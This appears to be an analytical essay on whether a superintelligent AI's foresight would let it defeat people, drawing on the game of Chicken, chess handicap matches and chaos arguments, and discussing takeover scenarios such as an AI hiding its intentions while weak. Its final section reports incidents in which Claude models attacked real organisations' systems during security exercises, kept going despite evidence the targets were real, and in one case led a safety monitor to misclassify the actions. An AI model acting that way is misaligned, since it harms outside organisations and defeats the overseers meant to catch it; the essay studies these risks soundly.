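In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best result for each driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. The table ranks the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ann's rank first and the predictor's second.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
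| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor always foresees what Ann will do, and Ann knows it. If she swerves, the predictor does best by driving straight, and she gets 2. If she drives straight, the predictor does best by swerving, and she gets 4. So Ann drives straight and the predictor swerves.

The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. He found it in six of the 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four results without ties. The paradox is a direct counterexample to the last two lines of the argument about the all-predicting machine, since Ann's resistance works because the predictor foresees it.

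The predictor needn't be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, analyse predictors who are right with probability p, and their method applies to Chicken too. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money, Ann's average winnings are

driving straight: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

swerving: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p.

Driving straight has the higher expected payoff whenever p, the probability that the predictor is right, is above one half. But a real crash is much worse than a payoff of 1 suggests. If Ann's payoff from a crash is −100 instead, driving straight is worthwhile only if the predictor is right more than about 98 per cent of the time. She is therefore safer defying a nearly omniscient predictor than a merely good one, which might misjudge her and kill them both.

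Brams points out that the paradox depends on Ann knowing that the predictor can foresee her choice. A machine might avoid the paradox by keeping its ability secret. It might also avoid it by committing first, for example by visibly throwing away its steering wheel, because Ann would then have to swerve. In a discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commenter observes that a rock wins at Chicken, so commitment requires no intelligence.

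Foresight isn't always an advantage. Brams thought that new rules letting players respond to each other's moves after their first choice could remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. The philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that nothing resolves this paradox in the ordinary version of such games.

In other games, foresight helps both sides. Many writers have treated the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken between the United States and the Soviet Union. Brams and Kilgour think the Americans ranked the results differently, preferring a naval blockade if the Soviets were going to withdraw their missiles but an air strike if they were going to keep them. If the Americans could predict the Soviets' choice, the Soviets would do better to withdraw, because withdrawing would bring them a compromise, their second-best result, while keeping the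 missiles would bring an air strike, their worst.

In Chicken, the predictor's best response to defiance is to give way, so its foresight helps the person who defies it. But in Brams and Kilgour's version of the crisis, the best response is to punish, so foresight discourages defiance. Their ranking fits some of what the Kennedy brothers said, but it is easy to choose rankings that fit a known outcome, so the crisis works better as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

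The same reasoning applies to an AI that can foresee what people will do. When people have firmly decided to switch it off if it crosses a certain line, and it can't stop them, its foresight gives it a reason not to cross that line. A bluff would not work, because the AI would foresee that people wouldn't follow through.

### Losing to a stronger chess player

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. An online supplement to the book, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, gives a short version of an argument that Yudkowsky has used for years. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that,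 similarly, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

In this argument the human is the one who can't predict, but the machine doesn't have to foresee much about its opponent either. Suppose one chess move wins a rook if the opponent overlooks a threat but loses a pawn otherwise, while another wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. Stockfish can choose the second without estimating how observant its opponent is. A program that looks for moves that are good against the best reply doesn't have to predict which reply will come. It has to evaluate positions well, which is different from having the knowledge of people described in line 1.

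Even that judgement can be imperfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that a beginner can recognise as a draw, because one side's extra pieces have no way through. Stockfish evaluates that side as winning. Yet its rating is about 3,700, while no human has ever exceeded 2,882. That gap implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in Stockfish's favour against the best player in history. The post concludes that an AI could likewise have strange weaknesses and still beat people in a struggle for control of the future.

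*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* reports that AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, lost 24 of the 1,200 games it played against Stockfish, another such program. Experts could also understand the purpose of most of its moves. So a player can be far stronger than any human and still be beatable and mostly understandable.

The chess argument doesn't depend on omniscience, so most of the evidence against omniscience doesn't refute it. It does assume that the machine's advantage in skill would outweigh any advantages people have, and unlike chess players, an AI and humanity might not start with equal forces.

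### How much of a head start is enough?

The blogger titotal tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* by playing the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. As an amateur rated about 1,100, titotal had an estimated one in 1.3 million chance of beating the program in a normal game.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| A queen | 90% |
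| Two bishops | 50% |
| A rook | 2% |

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish easily by avoiding complications and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and takes a long time to join the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the advantage. With the extra rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

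titotal concludes that intelligence can't overcome every disadvantage in resources, and that people could therefore win a war against a much smarter AI if they discovered it early. At that stage it would still depend on humans for electricity and servers, and every army in the world might be against it.

How large a head start people need against a chess program depends on the program. Stockfish plays as if its opponent were perfect, which is a poor way to recover from a losing position. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specialise in handicap games and play to exploit the mistakes that people tend to make. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives their results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. With an extra queen and very little time, Nakamura drew the match. With an extra rook and somewhat more time, he lost 9.5 to 4.5, and with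 an extra knight he lost 14 to 2.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody who started with an extra rook won a game with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something or ran short of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize offered to strong players who could beat the program when it started without either knight and each side had three minutes for the whole game. The organisers expected that winning the prize would probably take someone near the very top of world chess.

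These results support both sides. A player with a large enough head start still beats a superhuman opponent, but a head start that suffices against one program may not suffice against the next. Someone who had seen only titotal's games would have underestimated how well a machine can play without a rook. The results also show that foresight can help a weaker side, which can use its knowledge of how opponents go wrong to aim for positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

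Chess is a poor guide to how large humanity's head start would be. titotal admits that secrets, new technology and the chance to turn people against one another would all favour the more intelligent side. Commenters on the post add that an AI planning to seize power would probably hide its intentions while it was weak. But humanity may also have options that a chess player lacks, such as switching the opponent off or pausing to study it. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one question they leave open is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Their argument does show that being unable to imagine how an AI could win is no reason to feel safe. However, we can predict Stockfish's victory because we have seen the board, whereas nobody knows what advantages humanity and a superhuman AI would each start with.

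### Does chaos protect people?

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might give people some protection, because even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate an unpredictable person and gain precise, long-term control over them.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) disputes a kind of story people sometimes tell about AI. In the story, a machine in a sealed box says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with microscopic factories that kill everyone. The page argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point it would pass through a chaotic system that made the next step impossible to predict. It concedes that few people's fears depend on this particular story.

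Chaos is a good objection to any long plan that has to be complete before it starts, but a much weaker one against a machine that doesn't plan that way. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article points out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, people can't forecast rain a month ahead, so they build roofs. Another commenter suggests that an AI could look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

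titotal followed this advice against Stockfish by exchanging pieces to make the game simpler. Leela does the opposite when it is behind, because complications hurt its opponents more than they hurt Leela. Unpredictability doesn't automatically favour the side with less foresight. It favours whichever side copes with surprises better.

A machine can also correct its course as it goes. In the pinball game, errors grow about fivefold with each bounce. If a player could measure the ball's path after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path, the error would never grow much beyond half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. The player could then control the ball without being able to predict where an untouched ball would be after twelve bounces.

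Controlling something may be easier than predicting it. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that forecasting the weather a year ahead might take more resources than controlling the whole planet's weather. This comparison is a guess, but it reverses the usual fear that a machine would gain control by first foreseeing everything.

Heninger and Johnson's side can reasonably answer that correction requires continued access. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew. The same applies to controlling a person whose mind is partly chaotic. One commenter suggests that if a machine had to keep intervening to maintain its influence over someone, that person might escape it by going on a retreat in the countryside. The commenter adds that other people would also be making corrections, and that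 if they reacted faster than the machine, they could undo a small push with much less intelligence than it took to plan it.

The machine must also make its corrections in time. Suppose an error doubles every day and a plan fails once the error is a hundred times its original size. The error is 64 times its original size after six days and 128 times after seven, so the machine can't go a week without correcting it. Anything that interrupts the machine's access for that long would defeat the plan, even if nobody knew the plan existed.

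How much protection chaos offers depends on the machine's goal. A chatbot that someone talks to every day has regular opportunities to correct its influence on them. Some effects also don't need to be maintained. A machine trying to keep a town loyal for ten years would have to keep responding to what the townspeople did, but a bridge it had blown up would stay destroyed without further action. Chaos is a better safeguard against lasting, detailed control of people than against destruction.

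Researchers also disagree about how much intelligence helps with long-term goals. According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that it matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where people rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans assisted by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one.

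AI Impacts doubts that conclusion, even though it otherwise stresses the limits of prediction. It replies that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. The Swedish figures could mean that politicians and executives also need other qualities, such as charm. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how large the advantage would be. In matching pennies, a slightly better predictor is almost certain to win a long game but may easily lose a short one. A struggle between people and an AI could be decided by one lucky event, or by thousands of small decisions in which a slight advantage adds up.

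### Harm without foresight

AI systems have already harmed outsiders without foreseeing much. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

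In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment places more blame on the models, citing biased reasoning that led them to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers later replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that it was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might be doing real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain its behavior.

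The other models misjudged their situations in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of the replays it continued.

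None of these models needed to foresee how people would respond to each of its possible actions. They had a task and access to outside systems, and kept working for between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether an AI could defeat people who were trying to stop it. They do show that a system can do damage even when it badly misunderstands where it is.

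As in the dispute about chaos, the outcome depended on access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released products have.

Anthropic lacked foresight too, as its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It later built a simulated exercise with a similar flaw, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also tested new monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated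 and the actions as harming nobody.
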